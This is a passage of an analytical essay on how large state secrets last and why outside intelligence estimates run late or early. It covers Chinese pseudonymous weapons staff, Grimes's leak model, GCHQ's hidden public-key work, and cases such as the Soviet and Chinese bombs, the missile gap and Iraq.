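The 2025 Reuters investigation is a test of the aliases. Reporters learned of the Shenzhen laboratory, its purpose and even the false names, but their account doesn't identify any engineer who works there. This doesn't prove that the aliases worked, because the reporters may have known some names and left them out to protect their sources. In 1975, Bartke had the opposite gap: he could publish the scientists' names but not where they worked. Neither account gave readers a list of specialists at a known site, which is what pseudonymous staffing is supposed to prevent.

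### What the staff and the state give up

Most obviously, the staff lose credit for their work. Wang Ganchang died in 1998, a year before the public honours. *Chinese H-bomb physicist gets top award* (2015) reports that Yu Min lived to receive China's top science prize in 2015, at 89. Wang Chengshu, a physicist who moved to China's first uranium enrichment plant in 1961, accepted that her name would stay unknown however much she contributed, according to a profile published by the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST). Her profile and the Xinhua script about Wang Ganchang both suggest that their subjects could have won a Nobel Prize. Nobody can test that claim, and both sources are tributes, but the two physicists certainly gave up a great deal of open research.

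The state loses credit too. Before 1999 some foreigners claimed that China had stolen its bomb and rocket technology, and China could not easily answer them without naming the people who had done the work. Secrecy also hinders deterrence, because a rival has to believe that a weapon works. China eventually showed its nuclear achievements to Danny Stillman, a central figure in American nuclear intelligence, and Physics Today suggests that deterrence was probably one of the reasons.

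Secrecy also makes a job less attractive. Deng Jiaxian could not tell his closest family what he would be doing or where. He was not allowed to visit his seriously ill mother until after the 1964 test, and he barely reached her deathbed in time, according to Liu in the *South China Morning Post*. Even so, few Chinese scientists refused the government's call, according to Zuoyue Wang, who includes patriotism and professional ambition among their motives. The work also turned out to offer some safety. Nuclear weapons scientists escaped the worst violence of the Cultural Revolution, and in 1968 Premier Zhou Enlai ordered armed protection for several hundred scientists and engineers in advanced technology.

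A project that recruits from well-paid commercial jobs has to offer something more. China has offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $700,000. It is hard to say how much of this compensates for secrecy, since Lin Nan, who works openly, was recruited in the same drive. Recently retired engineers may be easier to persuade, because they face fewer professional constraints and have less need to publish.

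Hidden staff are also harder to check. When the FBI vetted workers for the Manhattan Project, it sometimes contacted their relatives or previous employers. The Shenzhen project could not ask ASML for a reference without revealing whom it wanted to hire. Former colleagues already on the project can vouch for a recruit, and managers who know the recruit's real name can read their old papers. A young engineer who knows a senior colleague only by an alias can't check their background in these ways, and may have to take their claims of expertise on trust.

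## How long a large secret lasts

Compartments and false names reduce the number of people who could expose a project. How much this helps depends on how likely each of those people is to talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate that likelihood. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, but his formula can be applied to any secret that many people share.

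### The Grimes model

Let N be the number of people who know the secret, and p the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate of exposure, or hazard, and assumes that leaks happen independently of one another. The chance that the secret is out by year t is then:

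chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 30,000 staff and ran its internet surveillance programme PRISM for about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it. The Public Health Service, with 6,700 officers, left black men in Tuskegee untreated for syphilis for 25 years after penicillin was known to cure it. The FBI's forensic department, with 500 staff, spent six years ignoring warnings that its methods were unsound. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a one in two chance of being exposed by the time it came out, and calculated the smallest p consistent with that. PRISM and Tuskegee both gave about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave 245 in a million. He used the lowest figure, 4.09 in a million, to favour the conspirators.

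With that value, a secret known to 5,000 people has a yearly hazard of about 2 per cent and an 18 per cent chance of exposure within ten years. If 100,000 people know, the chance reaches 63 per cent within three years. If compartments limit knowledge of the work's purpose to 100 people, the ten-year chance is about 0.4 per cent.

The choice of N makes an equally large difference for the Manhattan Project. Counting all 125,000 people employed at its peak gives a 70 per cent chance of exposure within three years. Counting only 2,000, roughly the most people at Los Alamos who could have known the project's purpose, gives 2.4 per cent. The American public did not find out before Hiroshima, which fits the smaller count better, although the larger count still leaves a 30 per cent chance of the secret lasting three years.

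### Problems with the estimate

The 0.4 per cent is probably too low. Grimes divided the risk among the NSA's entire staff, although he accepted that far fewer would have known about PRISM. Multiplying a p calculated that way by only the number of people who know is inconsistent. If 1,000 NSA employees had known, p would be about 120 in a million, and a secret shared by 100 people would have an 11 per cent chance of exposure in ten years. With the FBI's value for p, the chance would be about one in five. Compartments would still help a great deal, since 5,000 people would almost certainly give the secret away.

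There is some reason to count the wider staff, since employees who were never meant to know about a programme can expose it. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) quotes the philosopher M Dentith's observation that the whistleblowers in all three cases had discovered the wrongdoing without being part of it. Hagen replies that they did at least work inside the institutions concerned.

A more basic problem is that all three secrets came out. Nobody can count secrets that are still hidden, and leaving them out makes p look too high, a possibility Grimes acknowledged. His cases were also scandals, which gave people a moral reason to speak out. An engineer who believes a secret project is good for the country has less reason to speak out, so p may well be lower for ordinary state technology projects.

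Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the Tuskegee secret only from when he thought the study became unethical. The Public Health Service deceived the men from 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. Using 40 years reduces the Tuskegee p to 2.6 in a million, and the ten-year risk of exposure for 5,000 people from 18 to 12 per cent. This change is modest compared with the sixtyfold gap between Grimes's lowest and highest estimates of p.

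In the model, one leak is enough to expose a secret. In practice, people often ignore leaks. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden, with little effect. Snowden had documents to support his claims. Similarly, the hundreds of careless disclosures in the wartime leak investigations described earlier did not make the bomb public knowledge. For a state programme, p should be the chance that someone releases evidence others can check, which is smaller than the chance that someone talks.

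Grimes acknowledged that his model leaves out discovery from outside. It gives a uranium plant and a mathematical theorem the same chance of exposure if the same number of people know about them, even though a satellite can photograph the plant. This omission makes the model underestimate exposure, while the absence of long-lived secrets from its data makes it overestimate, so its result is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

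The formula also treats the yearly hazard as a probability, so it cannot exceed one however many people know. Even a secret shared by a whole country would have at most a 63 per cent chance of exposure in its first year, and would take three years to reach 95 per cent. Grimes's estimates for the largest supposed plots are all just above that three-year minimum, at 3.7 years for 411,000 people faking the Moon landings and 3.2 years for 714,000 drug-company employees hiding a cure for cancer. Using the expected number of leaks per year, p × N, as the hazard removes the cap and cuts the Moon-landing figure to about 1.8 years, but hardly changes the result for 5,000 people.

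Grimes had to correct a different error. He had also modelled a secret about a single past event, whose keepers gradually die. In one example the chance of exposure rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't go back in. Three days after publication a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients springing back to life. Grimes accepted the point. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced t multiplied by the hazard with the hazard added up over time:

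chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

Here N(s) is the number of keepers still alive at time s. For ageing keepers who start at an average age of 40, the chance of exposure within ten years now passes 5 per cent when the group has about 1,328 people, compared with 1,257 for a group of constant size. The results for constant groups, including those worked through above, are unchanged.

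The correction left p constant over time. The online magazine Little Atoms questioned this because some secrets matter less as the years pass. The model is useful for showing how quickly the risk of exposure grows with the number of people who know, but it can't give a believable date by which a particular programme should have been exposed.

### Disclosure lags in five cases

Actual cases give a rougher guide, provided we treat secrecy from the public and secrecy from rival governments separately. The table gives the date each secret was officially disclosed to the public and what is known about when rival governments found out.

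| Secret | Milestone | Rival governments | Official disclosure | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Army sets up the project, August 1942 | Soviet Union receiving information by February 1943 | August 1945 | 3 years |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | First flight, June 1981 | Unclear | November 1988 | 7 years |
| South Africa's bomb | First usable device, about 1979 | Soviet Union found a test site in 1977 | March 1993 | About 13 years |
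| US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites | Founded, September 1961 | Unclear for the office, but its satellites could be tracked | September 1992 | 31 years |
| Colossus, a British codebreaking computer | In use, early 1944 | No sign that Germany knew during the war | October 1975 | Over 31 years |

The last column mostly shows when a government decided to acknowledge a programme. The F-117, an American attack aircraft designed to be very hard to see on radar, was already a poorly kept secret by 1986. One crashed in California that July, the military sealed off the site, and newspapers reported the loss of a stealth fighter. A model-kit company was selling its own version that year, called the F-19, with smooth curves instead of the real aircraft's flat panels. When the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117, it released a single poor photograph. About two years before that,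 a careful newspaper reader could have known that the aircraft existed and what it was for, but not what it looked like.

The other official dates need similar care. American newspapers had printed the National Reconnaissance Office's name by the early 1970s. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs when President F. W. de Klerk announced that it had built them. The Soviet Union spotted South Africa's preparations for an underground test before the country had a usable bomb, so a rival's suspicion came before the milestone.

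The size of the workforce explains little of the difference in lag. The Manhattan Project had by far the largest workforce in the table and the shortest public lag, but the lag was short because the United States used the bomb. The Soviet biological weapons programme was also large and stayed hidden much longer. The secrets with the longest lags were an office and a machine inside a guarded building, both of which could operate out of public view. Five famous cases are too few to average, and they have the same flaw as Grimes's sample because all of them eventually came out.

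### Public-key cryptography, in secret and in the open

A mathematical idea can leave even less to find. In the 1960s, anyone who wanted to send a coded message first had to share a secret key with the recipient. James Ellis worked for the branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that protected government communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he wrote that supplying keys to the armed forces had become a problem. Like all his colleagues, he thought it obvious that secure messages needed a shared secret.

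He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the American company Bell Telephone. It proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient could subtract it because they knew exactly what they had added. The callers needed no shared key because the recipient took part in the encryption.

Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and one night in bed he thought of a proof that they could. He imagined three enormous look-up tables that anyone could own, including an enemy. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the second table to encrypt the message. The recipient decrypts it with the third table and the original random number, which was never sent. If the tables are big and random enough,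 nobody else can work out that number. Ellis described this in an internal report in January 1970, but he had no practical way to make such tables.

Clifford Cocks found a way to encrypt messages with a public key in 1973, about six weeks after joining GCHQ. He had been studying number theory, and in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* he recalls working on the problem at home in the evening. In his method, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder. Decrypting the message requires P and Q, which are extremely hard to find from N if they are large.

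In a toy example, P = 3 and Q = 5, so N = 15, and the message is 2. The sender raises 2 to the power 15, divides the result by 15 and transmits the remainder, 8. The recipient, who knows the primes, works with each separately. Dividing 8 by 3 leaves 2. For the other prime, the recipient first cubes 8 to get 512, and dividing that by 5 also leaves 2. The only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, the original message.

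A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised another scheme early in 1974 and later a simpler one. In the simpler scheme, two people exchange numbers openly and each uses them to calculate the same secret key. By the time he devised it, American researchers were approaching the same ideas. Readers can use Ellis's references to compare the written record on each side.

| Idea | GCHQ report | Open publication | GCHQ's lead |
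|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | About 6 years |
| A method based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 3 years 5 months |
| Williamson's simpler key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 3 months |

Ellis says that Williamson thought of the key exchange long before he wrote it up, so the three-month lead is a minimum. The public did not learn of GCHQ's work until December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's report. But the mathematics was in the open literature for more than 20 of those years, and the remaining secret was mainly that GCHQ had discovered it first.

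GCHQ made little use of its lead. Cocks says the agency seriously considered using his method but correctly judged it too expensive, because it would have needed special hardware and still been slow. Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, also blames isolation. Williamson wrote in one of his reports that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. An academic could have asked experts anywhere. Campbell also reports that a leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms treaties first read about the idea in *Scientific American* and started work at once. Cocks learned from the same magazine that outsiders had rediscovered his method.

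The secret lasted despite quite a lot of talk. GCHQ shared the work with its intelligence allies. In the early 1980s Whitfield Diffie, one of the American inventors, heard that the NSA's director had claimed in a speech that his agency discovered public-key methods in the early seventies. Campbell thinks the director may have been giving a garbled account of British work. Academics who collaborated with Cocks asked him awkward questions for years. None of this gave the public anything it could check, and a claim to have invented something first is particularly hard to verify after someone else has published it.

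GCHQ nearly disclosed the work in 1987, according to The Sunday Telegraph's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, but became cautious after Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his embarrassing memoir *Spycatcher*. A decade later, Cocks was due to give a public talk on a related subject, and the agency chose to release the story rather than have him dodge questions. Campbell says the papers went online on 16 December 1997, but *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) gives 1 December. Ellis had died shortly before the release.

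Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained that GCHQ had supplied only web versions of the papers, so nobody could check that their dates and wording were original. Diffie still accepted the substance of GCHQ's claim. GCHQ published Ellis's original 1970 papers only in 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*. Even the NSA's official 2021 tribute, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, credits Ellis with the prime-number method that Ellis himself attributed to Cocks.

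An outside search was unlikely to find this programme. A handful of mathematicians had produced some short reports, and GCHQ had bought no unusual materials and built no special plant. If GCHQ had put the method into thousands of machines, manufacturers and users could have noticed. An outsider's best clue was the state of open research. Once academics had solved the problem without secret help, it was reasonable to suspect that an agency employing many good mathematicians could have solved it a few years earlier, but the evidence supported no more than suspicion.

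Cryptographers looking for another secret now have a slight advantage over Diffie and Hellman, who had no official confirmation that there was anything to find. On 3 December 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery that threatens encryption algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The day before, the NSA had said that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries of this kind.

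## Why outside estimates fall behind, and when they run ahead

An outside estimate is a judgement of a programme's existence or progress by people who have no access to it. Secrets take time to come out, so these estimates tend to describe the past, and a fast-moving programme can be well ahead of them. Outsiders who know this sometimes overcorrect and report weapons that nobody has built. American estimates of foreign weapons are useful for studying both errors, because the government has declassified many of them and historians now know most of the right answers.

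### Four sources of delay

Evidence often arrives late because outsiders see a site only now and then, and a plant can start work between one sighting and the next. According to *The Chinese Test*, a State Department report (Hughes, 1964), American intelligence photographed China's uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou in 1959, when it had no electric power, and again in September 1963, when it looked complete.

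Even when analysts see signs of a programme, they have to believe them. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) recounts that in December 1962 the CIA drafted an estimate of when China would first test a bomb, but American intelligence chiefs left it as a draft "to await further evidence". How much proof people demand depends on which mistake they fear more. During the Second World War, American officials repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no serious bomb project. Joshua Rovner, writing in *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues), finds this understandable, because missing a Nazi bomb would have been far worse than chasing an imaginary one. Officials who are more afraid of raising a false alarm than of missing a programme set a higher standard of proof, and learn of real programmes later.

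A third cause of delay is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival must follow one's own route and get stuck in the same places. The rival may have found another method or stolen the plans, and it already knows that the technology can be built. The same assumption may lie behind the 2025 forecast by ASML, the only company selling EUV machines, that China would need many years to build one.

Finally, findings take time to reach the public, partly because publishing them can expose their sources. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the CIA's internal history of its worst missile estimates, stayed secret until 2011. But a government can publish early when that suits it. On 29 September 1964, 17 days before China's first nuclear test, the State Department announced that the test was coming, to reduce its effect on world opinion.

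### The arithmetic of lag

These delays add up. Call the total L months, and suppose that the programme's capability doubles every d months. Someone who treats evidence L months old as current misses the last L/d doublings, so the estimate is too low by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

If a figure doubles every six months and the outside estimate lags by 18 months, the estimate misses three doublings and the true figure is eight times the estimate. Each delay accounts for one doubling if waiting for evidence, convincing the analysts and publishing take six months each. With a doubling time of two years, the same lag makes the true figure only 1.7 times the estimate.

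An observer who knows the lag can correct for it by scaling the estimate up, but needs the right doubling time. If the lag is 18 months and the true figure doubles every six months, the estimate should be multiplied by eight. An observer who assumed a doubling time of nine months would multiply by four and get half the true figure.

The formula misleads when growth is not exponential. If a workshop adds ten machines every month, it has 240 after two years, but evidence 18 months old shows only 60, a quarter of the true number. After ten years it has 1,200, and equally old evidence shows 1,020, which is 15 percent too low. The formula also doesn't work for a threshold such as a first bomb, because a country with nine-tenths of the plutonium it needs still can't build one.

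Real programmes also stall and jump. Parkinson and Potter give the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as 4 in mid-1960, 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. An estimate based on year-old evidence would have been right in mid-1961, too low by a factor of 9.5 in mid-1962 and too low by a factor of 2.4 in mid-1963. No single doubling time fits those figures, and anyone who had applied one during the stall would have overestimated the number of launchers.

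### The Soviet bomb

American analysts first estimated a date for the Soviet bomb in October 1946, when they wrote that Moscow would probably have one between 1950 and 1953. They had very little evidence and warned readers that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork". Their projections, as Steury observes, then became more precise but less accurate. By December 1947 they doubted that a bomb could come before 1953, and in July 1948 they settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, before even the earliest date they had thought possible.

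The most accurate forecast of the period was the analysts' worst case. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts named as the "absolute lower limit". The first Soviet test took place about four months before that date.

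Steury blames the American timetable for leaving out the help the Soviet Union had from spies, German scientists and published American accounts. The analysts did undervalue that help. As late as 1950 the CIA did not believe that Moscow had gained anything from its spying on the Manhattan Project. But the timetable was off by only four months. The other three and a half years of the error came mostly from the supposed uranium shortage. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore that was at least half uranium, and had joined Britain in buying up foreign supplies, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. The analysts thought this would limit what the Soviet Union could do, but it only made the work more expensive. British intelligence relied on the same reasoning, though it forecast a bomb by January 1951.

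General Groves expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. He based this mainly on the weakness of Soviet industry, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. In May 1945 he telephoned an official of DuPont, the chemical company that had built the plutonium plant at Hanford. The official recalled that workers at an ammonia plant DuPont had built in Moscow let the machinery "pound itself to death". He said the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford.

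On 1 June 1945 Groves heard from executives of the firms that had built the American plants. DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, if they already had the basic plans. The vice president of Union Carbide thought they would need at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium by passing it as a gas through millions of fine barriers. The president of Westinghouse thought that, with captured German experts, they might have a pilot electromagnetic plant in as little as nine months, but would need at least three years to get it fully working.

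A country needs only one of these routes to get a bomb, so the shortest time matters most. The presidents of DuPont and Westinghouse had given minimums of three to five years, and the Soviet test came four years and three months after the meeting. Yet Groves became more confident of his 20-year estimate. In June 1948, 14 months before the Soviet test, he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union would have needed more than a decade even if the Americans had sent it every blueprint in 1945.

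### China's first test

By 1964 American analysts had much better pictures, and their error shrank from years to months. Photographs taken on 6–9 August showed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nor in western China, with bunkers nearby and a huge arc scraped into the ground around it. The analysts were sure this was a nuclear test site and thought it could be ready in about two months. Yet on 26 August, in the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), they judged that the test would probably not happen before 1965.

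They based their estimate on plutonium. The only Chinese reactor they knew of that could make it was at Baotou, and they believed it had started up in late 1963 at the earliest. They thought a bomb would take at least another 18 months, so they did not expect one before mid-1965. They admitted that finishing a test site with nothing to test was "incongruous". They explained it by citing other Chinese projects in which one part had run ahead of the rest, and the difficulty of building at such a remote site.

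They also considered whether they had missed a second reactor in China, and thought it unlikely. But they had photographed only about half the places where the geography would suit one. If a hidden reactor was equally likely to be at any of those places, finding nothing at half of them should only have halved the odds that it existed.

On 15 October the CIA's science office withdrew the August judgement. A new study of Baotou showed that the reactor had enough electric power to run by March 1963, so it might have started earlier than the office had thought. Chamberlain (1964), in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, now expected a test within six to eight months and warned that it could come at any time, and China exploded its bomb the next day.

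The reactor turned out to be irrelevant. Evidence the US Air Force collected after the explosion showed that the bomb contained uranium-235. Burr writes that the plant at Lanzhou had made the uranium. Before the test, most American experts thought that the plant's single building could not enrich uranium enough for a weapon. Even afterwards, Hughes reported that the explanations involving Lanzhou were "feasible but only just feasible". In the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), the agencies guessed that Lanzhou had done part of the work and that China had finished it by the electromagnetic method.

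The analysts had identified the right building and photographed it twice, but they were wrong about what it could do. The test site was the better guide to the date because they could interpret it without knowing how China had made the bomb.

The Air Force had been right about the year. When the CIA drafted its unpublished estimate in 1962, it suggested that a test was more likely some years after 1963, but the Air Force dissented and predicted one in 1963 or 1964. This may have been due less to better sources than to the Air Force's habit of expecting rivals to be further ahead. An agency with that habit will be right whenever a rival is early, and in the same years the Air Force was making the worst of the forecasts about Soviet missiles.

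### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik a few weeks later. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production of the missiles had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. A year later the American intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have, and the Air Force added its own higher figures for the later years. Parkinson and Potter compare both forecasts with the numbers the agencies worked out afterwards.

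| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts knew that the Soviet Union was still testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and concluded that it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was cumbersome, and its very cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. The analysts could learn how well the SS-6 flew by watching the tests, but they could not learn about this decision that way.

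In the spring of 1960, an American working group looking for the missing Soviet missiles reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only one, the known test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force concluded that the intelligence agencies were failing to find the evidence. The suspicion was reasonable at first, because U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

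CIA analysts had good reason to doubt it, though. They had asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and calculated that a Soviet force of about 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Cloud and distance could hide a launch pad, but could hardly hide all those workers and factories. American experience was useful here because the analysts used it to work out what traces a large programme must leave, rather than how long the work must take.

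Despite the doubts, the forecasts were still too high. In August 1960 the Air Force projected 700 missiles for mid-1963, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Even the lowest projection was more than double the actual number of launchers.

Better evidence brought the estimates close to the truth within about a year. The first American spy satellite to return usable pictures flew in August 1960, and in 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax that Khrushchev encouraged. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the real figure of 91. The Air Force dissented again, forecasting about 250.

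According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the public argument also compared the missiles the United States had so far planned with those the Soviet Union might build. This flawed comparison makes the rival look stronger, because its plans are unknown and people can imagine them to be as large as they like.

After being too high, the estimates became too low. By the mid-1960s the Soviet arsenal was growing unexpectedly fast (Pulcini 2022, *Breaking the ONE*), and the 1967 estimate projected many more ICBMs than the 1966 estimate had.

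### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They also judged, though the State Department's analysts dissented, that it had restarted its nuclear programme. Some of the case for biological weapons rested on an informant known as Curveball. After the invasion of March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

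Iraq had misled international inspectors in the past, and its cooperation in 2002 was inadequate, according to *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a 2021 article in *Intelligence and National Security*. So when American analysts found little evidence, they could readily attribute this to concealment. They came to treat concealment itself as a sign of guilt.

Concealment is evidence of a programme only if a state with one is more likely to conceal than a state without one. The likelihood ratio measures this difference as the probability of the evidence if the programme exists, divided by its probability if it does not. If nine in ten governments with secret weapons would obstruct inspectors, and six in ten governments in Iraq's position would do so without any, the ratio is 1.5, which raises a 50 per cent probability only to 60 per cent. Iraq no longer had such weapons, but its government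 had another reason to obstruct inspectors, since it wanted Iran to remain unsure whether the weapons were gone.

A search that finds nothing should also change an analyst's estimate, by lowering confidence that the weapon exists. If confidence rises whatever the search finds, there is no point in searching. The CIA's missile analysts avoided this mistake in 1960 by first asking what they should be able to see. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could have provided that test, but American intelligence did not accept that inspections had worked. Rovner cites the Iraq war as an example of the harm a false alarm can cause.

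### What the statistical studies found

Famous failures are a poor sample, and a single wrong forecast may be bad luck. If someone gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show whether the judgement was unsound. Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that the usual remedy is to score many judgements together.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation*, an article in *International Organization*, does this for American estimates of which countries would seek nuclear weapons. It covers 199 testable judgements from 1957 to 1966, most of them looking ten years ahead. A judgement counts as correct if the analysts gave the event better than even odds and it happened within the forecast period, or if they gave it worse than even odds and it didn't. The percentages in the article's online appendix work out as follows.

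| Years | Predicted that a country would go nuclear | Predicted that it would not |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 of 32 correct | 7 of 11 correct |
| 1960–66 | 43 of 51 correct | 92 of 105 correct |

Overall the analysts were right 78 per cent of the time. Their errors shifted from mostly false alarms in the 1950s (18, against 4 misses) to mostly misses in the 1960s (13, against 8 false alarms), as they stopped expecting countries such as Sweden, Italy and Japan to build bombs. They also became better at judging when to be certain. Of the events they treated as certain in the 1950s, 6 out of 14 happened, compared with 29 out of 31 in the 1960s.

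Spy satellites don't explain the improvement, because the first ones mostly watched other countries. But the 199 scored judgements are not independent tests, because West Germany and Japan account for 20 each. The study also left out 54 judgements that were too vague to score. With a ten-year window, analysts can be scored as correct even if a bomb arrives years before they expected it. The American forecast that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in 1953 would have counted as correct.

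*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. It includes only full assessments that agencies wrote for senior decision-makers. The agencies did not habitually exaggerate, except when they expected an arms race. More information about a country's intentions did not reliably make the assessments more accurate, but the country's attitude to non-proliferation agreements was a useful clue.

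In Good Authority, Alex Bollfrass summarises research on American, British and German estimates and reports that the British and Americans were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. When agencies erred after 1960, they underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they overestimated it. He treats Iraq as a major exception.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery found nearly the opposite in *Misunderestimation* (2006), which examines American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. *Misunderestimation* finds that overestimates were much more frequent than underestimates or correct estimates, and mainly blames the influence of existing policy. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, by 2010 Montgomery counted nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

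One of those examples now looks wrong. Montgomery doubted American warnings that North Korea was enriching uranium with centrifuges, but in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of them. Disclosure lag can also inflate a count of overestimates, because a scholar may mark a warning as false before the evidence for it comes out.

### Late or early

The two sets of results partly measure different things. Bollfrass scored individual assessments, so programmes that analysts wrote about more often carry more weight, whereas Montgomery's headline figure counts each country once. Montgomery's sample also includes states such as Libya and Iraq that tried to build a bomb and failed. If analysts predict a similar date for every suspected programme's first bomb, they will be too late for programmes that succeed quickly and too early for those that never succeed. This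 alone would make analysts appear to have underestimated the Soviet and Chinese programmes and overestimated the Libyan one, but it probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

Outsiders have mostly predicted too late a date for determined states that eventually succeeded, by almost four years for the Soviet bomb and by months for the Chinese one. They can't know beforehand which states will prove determined and succeed.

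Judgements about what states intended were more often premature, at least in the 1950s, and politicians went further than their officials. According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 more states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, while the Defense Department predicted eight. Only nine countries have them now, including those that already did in 1963.

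American agencies have been wrong in both directions about whether a programme exists. They were slow to detect Israel's nuclear programme, and held an official inquiry into the failure in January 1961. Four decades later, they believed Iraq still had a nuclear programme after it had ended. When analysts know that a weapon works but can't count how many there are, the size of the force is the easiest thing to exaggerate, as happened with the SS-6.

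British intelligence made several of these errors about India alone. In July 1965 its analysts overstated India's capability, claiming it could test a bomb within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. In 1969 they thought it unlikely that India would start a weapons programme in the next five years. They promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, but acknowledged that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice. By December 1973 they had come close to the truth, writing that India might develop nuclear explosives for officially peaceful purposes. India exploded one in May 1974, without ministers having received six months' warning.

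## Evidence from publications, hiring and missing names

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and keeping their research secret. He wrote to Stalin, recommending that the Soviet Union resume its own research and build a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, so he had a good idea of what other physicists ought to have been publishing.

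Flyorov had reached the right conclusion from a few journals, but it is hard to say how much his letter mattered, because Stalin had other sources. Soviet spies had reported British and American work on a fission weapon soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, which the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes to pressure from both his scientists and his spies.

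### How the fission papers disappeared

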